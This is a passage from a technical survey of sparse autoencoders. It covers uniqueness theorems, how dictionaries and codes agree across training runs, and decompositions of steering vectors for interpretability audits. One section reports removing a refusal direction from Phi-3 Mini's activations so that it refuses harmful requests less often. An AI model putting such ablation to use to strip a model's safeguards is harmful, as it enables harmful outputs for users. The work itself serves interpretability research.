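Suppose the code leaves a relative squared error of 0.166, so it explains 83.4% of the direction's squared length. If v has length 1, ε is √0.166 ≈ 0.407. With δ = 0.1, which would be an excellent dictionary, the bound is 0.815/√0.9 ≈ 0.86. Two codes that fit this well can therefore differ by up to 0.86 of the direction's length. A least-squares code with this error has a length between 0.87 and 0.96, so the permitted difference is nearly as large as the code itself.

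The bound allows a second code that replaces an atom of coefficient 0.61 with a different atom at the same strength, or one that flips the sign of a coefficient of 0.43. Either change alters the code by about 0.86 (0.61 × √2 or 2 × 0.43). If the atoms are roughly perpendicular, an atom with coefficient 0.61 accounts for more than a third of the direction's squared length, and an auditor would surely list it among the main findings.

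The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that such a rival exists. But perpendicular atoms, for which δ = 0, already allow a large part of this freedom. Let

v = 0.82d₁ + 0.41d₂ + 0.41d₃

and allow two atoms. The supports {d₁, d₂} and {d₁, d₃} both leave a relative squared error of about 0.166, and the codes differ by 0.58. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ stood for flattery, medicine and caution, one auditor could report flattery and medicine while another reported flattery and caution. The conflict disappears with a third atom, so it is worth plotting the error against the number of atoms before settling on k.

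Less favourable dictionaries give weaker bounds. A pair of atoms with cosine −0.82 makes δ at least 0.82, and the bound becomes 1.92 times the direction's length, which rules out almost nothing. The bound must be below 0.2 to guarantee that an atom with coefficient 0.2 appears in every equally good code. With δ = 0.1, this requires a relative squared error below 0.9%.

The algorithms also have guarantees for inexact vectors. *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations* (Tseng, 2009) sharpens a result by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, who showed that OMP and an ℓ1 method with an error tolerance can approximately find the sparsest code if that code is sparse enough and the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Tropp proves that if the Babel function μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the error of OMP after k rounds is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error that any k atoms can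 achieve. For k = 20 the factor is 11, so if the best error were 0.1 of the direction's length, the bound would be 1.1, which is larger than the error from using no atoms at all. Tropp regards the theorem as qualitative.

Tropp also proves an intermediate result that is more useful for an audit. As long as the current error is well above the best achievable error, OMP keeps choosing atoms that belong to *every* best k-atom approximation. With perpendicular atoms and k = 20, the current error must be more than √21 ≈ 4.6 times the best one. If the best error is again 0.1, the guarantee covers only the choices OMP makes while its error exceeds 0.46, or until it has explained about 79% of the squared length. Overlap between atoms makes the guarantee stop earlier, and Tropp's theorem covers only dictionaries with μ₁(k) below 1/2, which excludes any dictionary with the −0.82 pair. Even so, the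 result supports treating the first few atoms of a greedy decomposition as firmer findings than the last few.

### Whether the rebuilt vectors still steer

A decomposition that loses the steering effect has missed something that matters to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues linked many such losses to applying the encoder to steering vectors, and mentioned gradient pursuit as an alternative. Keeping the effect is weaker evidence that a decomposition has found the right atoms. The reconstruction from a least-squares code with a relative squared error of 0.166 has a cosine of 0.91 with the original vector, so it will often steer in much the same way whichever atoms it uses.

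Conmy and Nanda tested steering separately from Smith's work on inference-time optimisation, using the SAE encoder on ordinary activations. One of their vectors, made by subtracting the activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger", made GPT-2 XL's text angrier. The strongest atom on the last token of "Anger" contributed only 16% of the total activation. Added alone, it made the text angry more effectively than the full vector did for the same damage to the model's predictions. The atom is clearly relevant, but identifying it does not give a decomposition of the full vector.

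Their other vector was the activation for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the activation for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Rebuilding both activations with the SAE before subtracting gave a vector that steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. A vector built from only the interpretable atoms in the positive sentence steered worse than the original at every strength. Subtracting the three to five strongest atoms found only in the negative sentence improved it drastically, but Conmy and Nanda could not explain why. A list of the obvious wedding features would have omitted atoms that the steering depended on.

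In the forum post on Phi-3 Mini, gradient pursuit and subtracted codes led to the same two atoms. FISTA, a standard algorithm for the penalised form of basis pursuit, also found them once the penalty was strong enough to leave only two atoms. Judging by the texts that activated them most, both atoms were related to refusal, and one seemed to respond mostly to apologies. A greedy method and an ℓ1 method should agree when the exact recovery condition holds, but they could also agree simply because two atoms stand out from the rest.

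To test the rebuilt refusal vector, the researchers removed that direction from the model's activations at every layer and counted how often the model still refused harmful requests. Removing the two-atom version reduced refusals more than removing the original did, with no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It worked nearly as well as removing a direction trained specifically for the purpose. But the original may have been a weak baseline, because the researchers had extracted it indirectly from the weights of a modified Phi-3. They used only 100 samples, and they warn that the results got worse with more or fewer atoms.

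The decomposition worked less well for sycophancy. A three-atom version of the Phi-3 sycophancy vector had less effect than the original. When asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the model first agreed, then explained why it was a bad idea. The atoms were also hard to interpret. One was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, and another appeared to respond to repeated phrases.

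The most systematic test used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes images as well as text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) built 50 steering vectors, each the difference between the model's mean activations on two classes of image. Adding a vector made the model describe a picture of one class as if it showed the other. To decompose the vectors, they gave each of about 32,000 SAE atoms a positive or negative coefficient and a random on-off mask. Gradient descent then adjusted both to raise the cosine similarity between the atoms' weighted sum and the vector while keeping few masks on. Fewer than 100 atoms were enough for a good approximation, and random vectors of the same dimension needed more.

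Versions with as few as 20 atoms steered about as well as the originals. A language model scored the replies for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target class, and human ratings agreed well with its scores. The signs of the coefficients also made sense, since atoms with positive coefficients were active on images of the target class and those with negative coefficients on images of the original class. These results are good evidence that the 20 atoms account for most of the effect, but weaker evidence that no other 20 could, because the 20-atom fit is looser than the 100-atom one and so allows more alternative sets. Repeating the optimisation with new random masks would be an easy way to look for them.

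Matching-pursuit SAEs also use the search during training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the encoder with a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps, so the dictionary adapts to the algorithm that will later use it. On four vision models, these SAEs explained more of the activations' variance than standard ones with the same number of atoms. Their error also kept falling when they used more atoms than in training, whereas the error of TopK SAEs could rise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* shows theoretically that matching pursuit can find the right atoms even in a highly coherent dictionary, provided that the large cosines occur only within small groups of atoms.

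The evidence for language is a preliminary experiment on a four-layer model of about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With a dictionary of 100 atoms, the matching-pursuit SAE again kept improving as the researchers let it use more of them. They measured reconstruction error and overlap between atoms but did not rebuild any steering vectors, so whether these dictionaries give better decompositions of behavioural directions is still open. The published encoder would also need a small change to decompose such directions, because it selects the atom with the largest signed dot product rather than the largest absolute one and so cannot use an atom with a negative coefficient.

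## When training recovers the same dictionary

Training an SAE produces both the dictionary and the codes from activations alone. Even if every code is unique given its dictionary, a second training run could produce different atoms, and so a different decomposition of the same direction. Well before SAEs became popular, mathematicians worked out the conditions under which sparse data allow only one dictionary. Researchers have since extended these theorems to SAEs, but the reconstruction errors of real SAEs are far too large for the guarantees to apply.

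### What counts as the same dictionary

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. Reordering the atoms changes no sum as long as the coefficients move with them. Nor does doubling an atom and halving its coefficients, or reversing an atom and flipping the signs of its coefficients. In symbols,

Dz = (DΛ⁻¹Pᵀ)(PΛz)

where P reorders the entries and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. SAE atoms have length 1, which leaves only order and sign. Non-negative codes also fix the sign, because reversing an atom would make its coefficients negative.

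Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call a dataset's sparse coding unique if every other k-sparse coding of the data with a dictionary of the same size differs from it only in these ways. The dictionary's size must be limited because a dictionary with one atom per example can rebuild any dataset perfectly with one-atom codes.

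### The classical theorems

*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proves that exact sparse data can determine the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough and the examples are numerous and varied enough. The simplest case is k = 1, where every example is a multiple of one atom and one example per atom is enough. Suppose a second dictionary of the same size also fits the data. It must contain an atom parallel to each example, and since no two of the original atoms are parallel, examples from different original atoms need different atoms in the second dictionary. These atoms make up the whole second dictionary, so it must match the original.

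At k = 2, a single example no longer determines an atom. Examples that use the same two atoms lie in the plane those atoms span, and any two that aren't parallel determine that plane. If the rival dictionary also uses one pair of atoms for both examples, its pair spans the same plane. Once all the planes match, the atoms match too, because the plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ only along d₁. For larger k, k-dimensional subspaces replace the planes, and Hillar and Sommer prove that matching all of them still forces the atoms to match.

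The difficulty is that the rival might use different supports for examples that share a support in the original. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. If k·C(m, k) examples share a support in the original, at least k of them must also share one in the rival, because the rival has only C(m, k) possible supports. Applying this to every support takes k·C(m, k)² examples. Fewer are needed if the coefficients are random, because k + 1 random examples with different supports almost never fit into one k-dimensional subspace. Then k + 1 examples on every support are enough, or (k + 1)·C(m, k) in total.

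For 4,096 atoms, the smaller total is about 25 million at k = 2 and about 10⁹⁸ at k = 40. By comparison, Nelson and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs on 512 million tokens. The calculated totals are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that learning succeeds with less data in computer experiments. Valentin and colleagues cite a minimum that applies to every method when the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian. This minimum grows with the square of the number of atoms and with the ratio of noise to signal, so doubling the dictionary quadruples it. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, call the number of samples required a basic open problem.

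The 2006 theorem, as Hillar and Sommer restate it, requires any rival dictionary and its codes to meet the same conditions as the originals. It therefore left open whether a rival that doesn't meet them could fit the same data. Hillar and Sommer dropped the conditions on the rival, so with enough examples, any dictionary of the right size that rebuilds the data exactly from k-sparse codes is the original one, whichever algorithm found it.

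### Varied supports and small errors

More data does not help if the supports never vary. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are always active together, with coefficients that vary independently. The data then determines only the plane they span, and d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, rescaled to length 1, would fit the data equally well. If the two coefficients also keep a constant ratio, a single atom can replace both.

But the data need not contain every combination of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar require only that the observed supports containing any given atom share no other atom, and that every atom appear in equally many supports. For example, we can arrange 4,096 atoms in a 64 × 64 grid and use only the rows and columns as supports. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and column, so 128 supports are enough. Their theorem still needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) examples on each support, because a rival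 dictionary could represent examples from one support using many different supports. They note that a practical amount of data suffices if the rival uses only a moderate number of supports. However, an SAE with k = 40 may use a new support for almost every token, so that few tokens share one.

The dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition for every set of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar take five perpendicular atoms and a sixth equal to d₁ + d₃ + d₅. Atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are dependent, so some two-atom codes are not unique. If the data contain only neighbouring pairs (counting atom 6 as a neighbour of atom 1), no two observed pairs together make up the dependent set, and the data still determine the dictionary.

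Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for error. If ε is below a threshold and a rival dictionary fits every example within ε, each of its atoms lies within a constant times ε of an original atom. Above the threshold, a rival dictionary can merge atoms. With perpendicular atoms and one-atom examples of length 1, the average of d₁ and d₂ is within 0.71 of both, so it can replace both if errors of that size are acceptable. Their theorem also covers a rival dictionary with too many atoms. In the grid example, each extra atom reduces the number of guaranteed matches by at most one, so a dictionary of 5,000 atoms would contain at least 3,192 of the 4,096 originals.

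### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues include the codes in their definition of identifiability because some dictionaries leave the codes undetermined. Their proof uses a dictionary with k perpendicular atoms and two extra ones in the plane of the last two. For k = 2, the atoms could be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ ≈ (0.89, 0.45), d₄ ≈ (0.45, 0.89)

The vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also about 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second. Both encoders are continuous and reconstruct equally well. Two runs could therefore return identical dictionaries but share no active atoms.

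However, this dictionary is very unusual because all of its atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace. At k = 40, it could only reconstruct activations that nearly fit into 40 of their 768 dimensions. The proof doesn't show that real SAE dictionaries have this defect, and only measuring them can settle whether they do.

### Checking only the supports that occur

Nelson and colleagues define approximate RIP by drawing two inputs at random and taking the union S of their supports, which has up to 2k atoms. The dictionary satisfies approximate RIP at level δ if, for almost every such union, the RIP inequality holds with constant δ for every code supported on S.

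An auditor can test one union by computing the eigenvalues of its table of dot products, which is at most 80 × 80 when k = 40. The union passes if every eigenvalue lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

The experiments instead report the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, averaged over all atoms in S. To choose S, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs on one input, which tends to select atoms that overlap. Random atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768 ≈ 0.10. On Pythia, the standard TopK SAE scores 0.183 and the lowest-scoring SAE they trained scores 0.114, so the selected atoms overlap only moderately on average.

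A low average does not establish the condition. Eighty random atoms score about 0.10 but have δ near 0.75. Two identical atoms would add only 0.025 to the score but would make δ at least 1, and the theorem requires δ below 1. Publishing the smallest eigenvalue over many sampled unions would be more informative.

The theorem also requires varied data. For every atom, there must be two supports in the data that share only that atom. For any two atoms, there must be two supports with no atom in common, each containing one of the two. These supports can be rare in principle. If one atom is active on every token, the first condition fails for every other atom, because all supports share the always-active one.

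The last assumption is that the coefficients vary in all k directions for each support. Nelson and colleagues originally required one batch of k sufficiently different codes on each support. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, with help from the model GPT-6 Astra, they found that this was too weak, because the k activations must also share a support in the *second* SAE. The same difficulty increases the classical sample sizes. They now assume that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume. Some batch of k sufficiently different codes then always shares a support in the second SAE, however that SAE divides the region among its supports.

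### The near-identifiability theorem

The proof resembles the argument about planes. A varied batch of activations with support S in one SAE and support T in the other forces the spans of S and T to be close, because both nearly contain the same activations. Two supports that share only atom i then correspond to two supports of the second SAE that also share exactly one atom, and this becomes the partner of atom i. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error of either SAE and ζ the smallest singular value of the batch's codes, which is large when the codes differ in every direction. Partners then differ by at most

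2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The two codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) plus a second term that is also roughly proportional to ε. The first term is the bound for two codes over one shared dictionary, and the second accounts for the small differences between the two dictionaries' atoms.

Both bounds go to zero as ε does, if everything else stays the same. But they apply only if

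ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

This condition is strict even in the most favourable case, where the activations have length 1, the atoms in every union are perpendicular (δ = 0), and the codes in the batch are perpendicular too (ζ = 1). At k = 40, ε can then be at most 0.0066, a relative squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia has an average error of 0.148, more than 3,000 times as large, and the condition must hold for every input, not just on average.

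Without a favourable batch, the proof guarantees a value of ζ by dividing the volume of the codes among all C(4096, 40) possible supports of the second SAE. This value is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the length of the longest activation. A sharper proof could surely guarantee a larger one. As it stands, the theorem identifies conditions under which runs must agree in the limit, but it gives no usable tolerance for a real SAE.

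Lean has verified the explicit bounds, given suitable batches, and a written proof derives those batches from the volume assumption. The formalization also showed that the bounds don't require any two atoms to sometimes appear in supports with no atom in common, or the coefficients to be the least-squares ones. They still require something stronger, that both SAEs satisfy approximate RIP. So unlike the theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Garfinkle and Hillar, this one doesn't rule out a badly conditioned alternative that fits the data just as well.

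### How well the runs agreed

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, training each several times with different random seeds. AbsTopK keeps the k largest outputs in absolute value, so its codes can have negative coefficients. iSAE, for "identifiable SAE", adds a penalty on the overlap score above. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with five repeated steps, each of which can correct the previous step's code.

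They paired the atoms of two runs to make the cosines as large as possible, then reported the mean absolute cosine. For each input they also computed the support overlap, the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They then computed new codes for the learned dictionaries with OMP, to see whether a better search would increase the agreement between runs. All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms, 768 dimensions and k = 40.

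| Data | SAE | Squared error | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Overlap with OMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
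| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The synthetic data are exact sums over 4,096 random atoms, and support overlap between two runs rises from 0.113 with TopK to 0.997 with iSAE-ME. On a typical input, two TopK runs share about 8 of their 40 active atoms, while two iSAE-ME runs share practically all of them. TopK was unlikely to do well here because the synthetic coefficients are positive or negative with equal probability. A non-negative code therefore needs two opposite atoms for each true one, or 8,192 in total, and the TopK dictionary has only 4,096. Much of the improvement comes from matching the model to the way the researchers generated the data.

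In the AbsTopK row, two runs learn nearly the same atoms, and OMP finds nearly the same codes with either set, but the one-pass encoders agree on only about half. The five-step encoder removes this gap. The penalty makes no difference on these data, where random atoms are already well separated.

The penalty may even do harm when the true atoms overlap. In a second synthetic test, where the true atoms came from clusters, iSAE had a much better overlap score than iSAE-ME (0.095 against 0.230). But its support overlap was much lower (0.497 against 0.873), and its squared error was much higher (0.319 against 0.040). Most likely, iSAE-ME found something close to the true clustered atoms, while the penalty pushed iSAE's atoms apart.

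On Pythia, two TopK runs have an atom similarity of 0.813 but a support overlap of 0.398, which means that they share about 23 of 40 active atoms. Comparing only the dictionaries would make the runs seem to agree much better than they do. Allowing signed codes is a small change, but it raises the overlap to 0.631, or about 31 of 40, and cuts the average distance between matched codes from 49% of their length to 21%. Signed codes also suit the differences between activations that an auditor wants to explain.

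Adding the penalty lowers the overlap again, to 0.526, although OMP gives more overlap for the penalised dictionaries than for the others. On this evidence, it is hard to recommend the full iSAE over plain AbsTopK for language models. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raises overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 with the encoder and from 0.374 to 0.386 with OMP. The tables don't show how much overlap varies between pairs of runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

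In every real-model comparison, the codes found by OMP agree less between runs than those from the trained encoders. If the dictionaries determined the codes well, OMP's careful search should agree at least as well as an encoder's single pass. Part of the encoders' agreement may therefore come from biases they all learn in training, such as a tendency to choose the same one of two near-equal codes. Such biases would make the results more repeatable without making the alternative codes fit any worse.

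### When lower error comes with less agreement

On Pythia, iSAE-ME has the lowest error and also the lowest atom similarity and support overlap. The same is true on DINOv2, where its error is 0.191 and its support overlap is 0.356. The theorem allows this because it limits how much two runs can differ only when the error is tiny. At larger errors, runs can differ more even as the error falls. The synthetic runs don't meet the condition either, since a squared error of 0.001 is more than 20 times too large, but they match almost perfectly.

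Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation. They think runs of the more flexible model settle on different solutions even though a better common one exists. They also say their SAEs may be too small for the data, in which case there may be no best dictionary for the runs to converge on. When activations are not exact 40-sparse sums over any 4,096 atoms, many dictionaries can approximate them about equally well, and a better encoder may find more of them. Training larger and less sparse SAEs would help to distinguish the two explanations, because disagreement caused by lack of capacity should shrink as the error fell towards zero, whereas optimisation problems could persist.

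The matched codes from iSAE-ME do agree more closely than those from TopK, differing by 30% of their length rather than 49%, although their supports overlap slightly less. The disagreements in iSAE-ME must therefore involve smaller coefficients. An auditor who reports only the largest coefficients might see more consistent findings than the overlap suggests.

### Recovering the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to study when an SAE recovers the true features. Each feature is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise, and the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Their SAE has no biases and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They show that an SAE whose atoms are the true directions minimises the error when the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

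Even this SAE can return the wrong features. In one of their examples, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two features nearly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. The squared error is 1.28 in the features but 0 in the activation, so training has no reconstruction error to correct.

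Another example uses three directions at 120° with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. A better search would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuilds the activation exactly but still gives the wrong strengths, because adding equal amounts of all three directions leaves the activation unchanged. No method that looks for the sparsest code can recover features that were not sparse enough.

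Cui and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds as S, the average fraction of inactive features, approaches 1, and that the solution is then unique if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. The proof relies on inputs that almost never have two active features. With 4,096 features, that requires an S well above 0.9998, whereas an average of 40 active features gives an S of 0.99. The setting of the proof is therefore essentially the k = 1 case of the classical theorems.

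Cui and colleagues also assume that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, which allows 1,536 directions, so the result can't cover a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for that model. When features are less sparse, they compensate by giving less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that mix more features. This seems better suited to individual neurons than to the residual stream, whose coordinates need not mean anything.

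The uniqueness theorems don't establish whether a training algorithm can find the solutions they describe. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that their algorithm recovers all the features when the data follow their statistical model and specific conditions hold. The model treats activations as non-negative sparse sums of unknown features, which may outnumber the dimensions. During training, the algorithm adjusts each atom's bias so that the atom is active about as often as a target set for it.

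Their definition of recovery is looser in that it lets a rival dictionary split a feature into several atoms, as long as a non-negative combination of those atoms points in almost the same direction as the original. A dictionary with an atom for sport may therefore count as equivalent to one with atoms for tennis and football. The two would not be equivalent under Nelson and colleagues' definition, and auditors using different dictionaries would list different atoms.

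The practical version of the algorithm divides the atoms into ten groups with target frequencies from 10% down to 0.1%, but the proof covers only a single group. Chen and colleagues trained it three times on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted how many atoms had a close match in both other runs. TopK was the least consistent, but an SAE with an ordinary penalty on the sum of the coefficients was more consistent than the new method in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of about 66,000 atoms, ranked by how strongly or distinctively they responded, and did not include the codes.

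### What an auditor can test

| Result | Main assumptions | Can an auditor test them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hillar and Sommer | Exact k-sparse sums, spark above 2k, enough examples on every support | Exactness fails, and the number of examples is out of reach at k = 40 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Small error, observed supports that isolate each atom, many examples on each | Isolation yes, but the number of examples is again out of reach |
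| Nelson and colleagues | Tiny error on every input, approximate RIP and varied codes in both SAEs | Mostly yes, by sampling, and the error is far too large |
| Cui and colleagues | Independent features, almost never two at once, no positive cosines | Only for learned atoms, and impossible with more than 2d atoms |
| Chen and colleagues | Non-negative sparse sums that follow a particular statistical model | Not directly, because the true features are unknown |

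Most of the testable assumptions concern a trained SAE and its codes. An auditor can measure the error on each input, compute eigenvalues for sampled unions of supports, and look for pairs of supports that isolate each atom. A learned dictionary can provide evidence, but not proof, that the network's activations are sparse sums of fixed features.

Inspecting the atoms by eye is a poor substitute for these tests. Hillar and Sommer describe dictionaries learned from randomly compressed images. The atoms look like noise, but their codes match those learned from the full images.

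A change in behaviour can be explained by the difference between two codes. If the matched codes of two trained SAEs differ by at most ε_z on every activation, then this difference changes by at most 2ε_z from one training run to the next, and so does an average of such differences. But the difference is often much shorter than the codes themselves. Suppose codes of length 1 disagree by 0.21, the average for AbsTopK on Pythia, and the difference of interest has length 0.1. The two runs could then disagree about it by up to 0.42, roughly four times its length. As with reconstruction errors, averaging over many prompts removes only the part of this disagreement that varies at random.

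## How far trained dictionaries agree across seeds, sizes and data

The uniqueness theorems apply only when reconstruction errors are far smaller than trained SAEs achieve, so researchers have to measure how well real dictionaries agree. Since 2025, several groups have trained batches of SAEs on the same model and counted how many atoms reappear. Their figures range from under 2% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they train the SAEs and what they count as a match.

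### What counts as the same atom

Comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Best-match pairing gives each atom its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several atoms can share a partner. The choice of method rarely matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026), and the two sets of matched atoms were 98% the same.

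The threshold for counting two atoms as the same matters more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) requires a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of just under 46°, and most later studies use the same threshold. Chance alone would not produce such a match, because with 32,768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, an atom's best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

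A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for comparing decompositions, though. If two atoms in one dictionary were this similar, its mutual coherence would be at least 0.7, and the coherence test would guarantee uniqueness only for one-atom codes. Two perpendicular atoms can both match the same third atom, because the atom halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If an auditor replaces an atom with a counterpart at cosine 0.7, the best multiple of the counterpart captures only 49% of the atom's squared length.

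Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched atoms have the same effect in the network. Li removed one atom's contribution from every token at one layer of a vision model, did the same with its match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Even among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, 11% to 41% failed.

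A short calculation shows why 0.7 is not enough. At the edited layer, the relative squared difference between the two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between their activation strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r is cρ, which leaves 1 − c²ρ². Even if two atoms are active on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions, a cosine of 0.7 leaves a difference of 0.51. Getting below a quarter takes a cosine of at least 0.87. Differences at the edited layer predicted the outcome at the model's output for about 99% of pairs, so an auditor could use this cheaper comparison for most atoms.

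### Agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose match the atoms of two SAEs by running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They count an atom as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Pythia-160M, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

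The unshared atoms, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are often easy to interpret. One orphan in the Pythia pair responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. More runs recover some of the missing atoms, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in each still appeared in none of the others.

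Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64, to measure how often individual atoms reappear across runs. They took one SAE and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its atoms. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few atoms were near that average, and most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. About half were stable, which the study defines as reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

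This looks much better than 42%, but the criteria differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder atoms and accept the best match, and they used a different model, layer and dictionary size. The training recipe also has a large effect, as their comparison of SAE types on the same layer shows:

| SAE type | Active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
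| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of coefficients | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each atom) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The penalised SAE is the most stable and the least accurate. But greater stability doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In the third row, JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable atoms. Longer training helped TopK only at first, as its share of unstable atoms fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

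Paulo and Belrose also found the penalised SAEs more stable than TopK, whereas Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported the opposite for the settings they chose. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) notes this conflict and also that a new "seed" changes different things in different studies. Some vary the starting weights and keep the data order fixed, and others do the reverse. Paulo and Belrose fixed the data order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their runs probably agree more than fully independent ones would.

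Song and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.80 between the matched atoms of TopK SAEs on language model activations, and argue that researchers should routinely report this number. It takes little compute, but it doesn't show the two groups that Gerasimov and colleagues found. The average is 0.80 if every atom has a match at 0.80, but also if three quarters of the atoms match perfectly and the rest match at 0.20.

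As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable atoms collapsed, although many atoms still got plausible descriptions with high scores. This supports the idea that an atom's reproducibility depends on what the network has learned, while a plausible description is not evidence of learning.

### Whether the stable atoms matter most

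An auditor could ignore the atoms that vary between runs if those atoms had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting randomly chosen stable atoms to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable atoms because these are active less than half as often. Removing the stable atoms harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tro", while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings.

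Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the atoms with the largest effects were much less likely to have a match in another run than atoms overall. They ranked atoms by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5–11% of the top 50 atoms had a match, compared with 47–63% of all atoms.

The cause is a single dominant direction. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, mostly at particular tokens, and in the middle layers these put 70–99.9% of the variance along one line. Call that direction p, and let q be any direction perpendicular to it. A dictionary can represent p with one atom, or with two atoms such as

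t₁ = 0.28p + 0.96q and t₂ = 0.28p − 0.96q

Then 14p equals 25t₁ + 25t₂, because the q parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active atoms, so when there is room for both, it doesn't favor the single atom over the pair, and q can differ in every run. Such atoms appear so important because removing t₁ leaves 7p − 24q, which has a large q component that wasn't in the activation.

A penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients distinguishes the two, because the sum is 14 for the single atom and 50 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error each changed by less than 1%. Removing p from the activations before training also worked.

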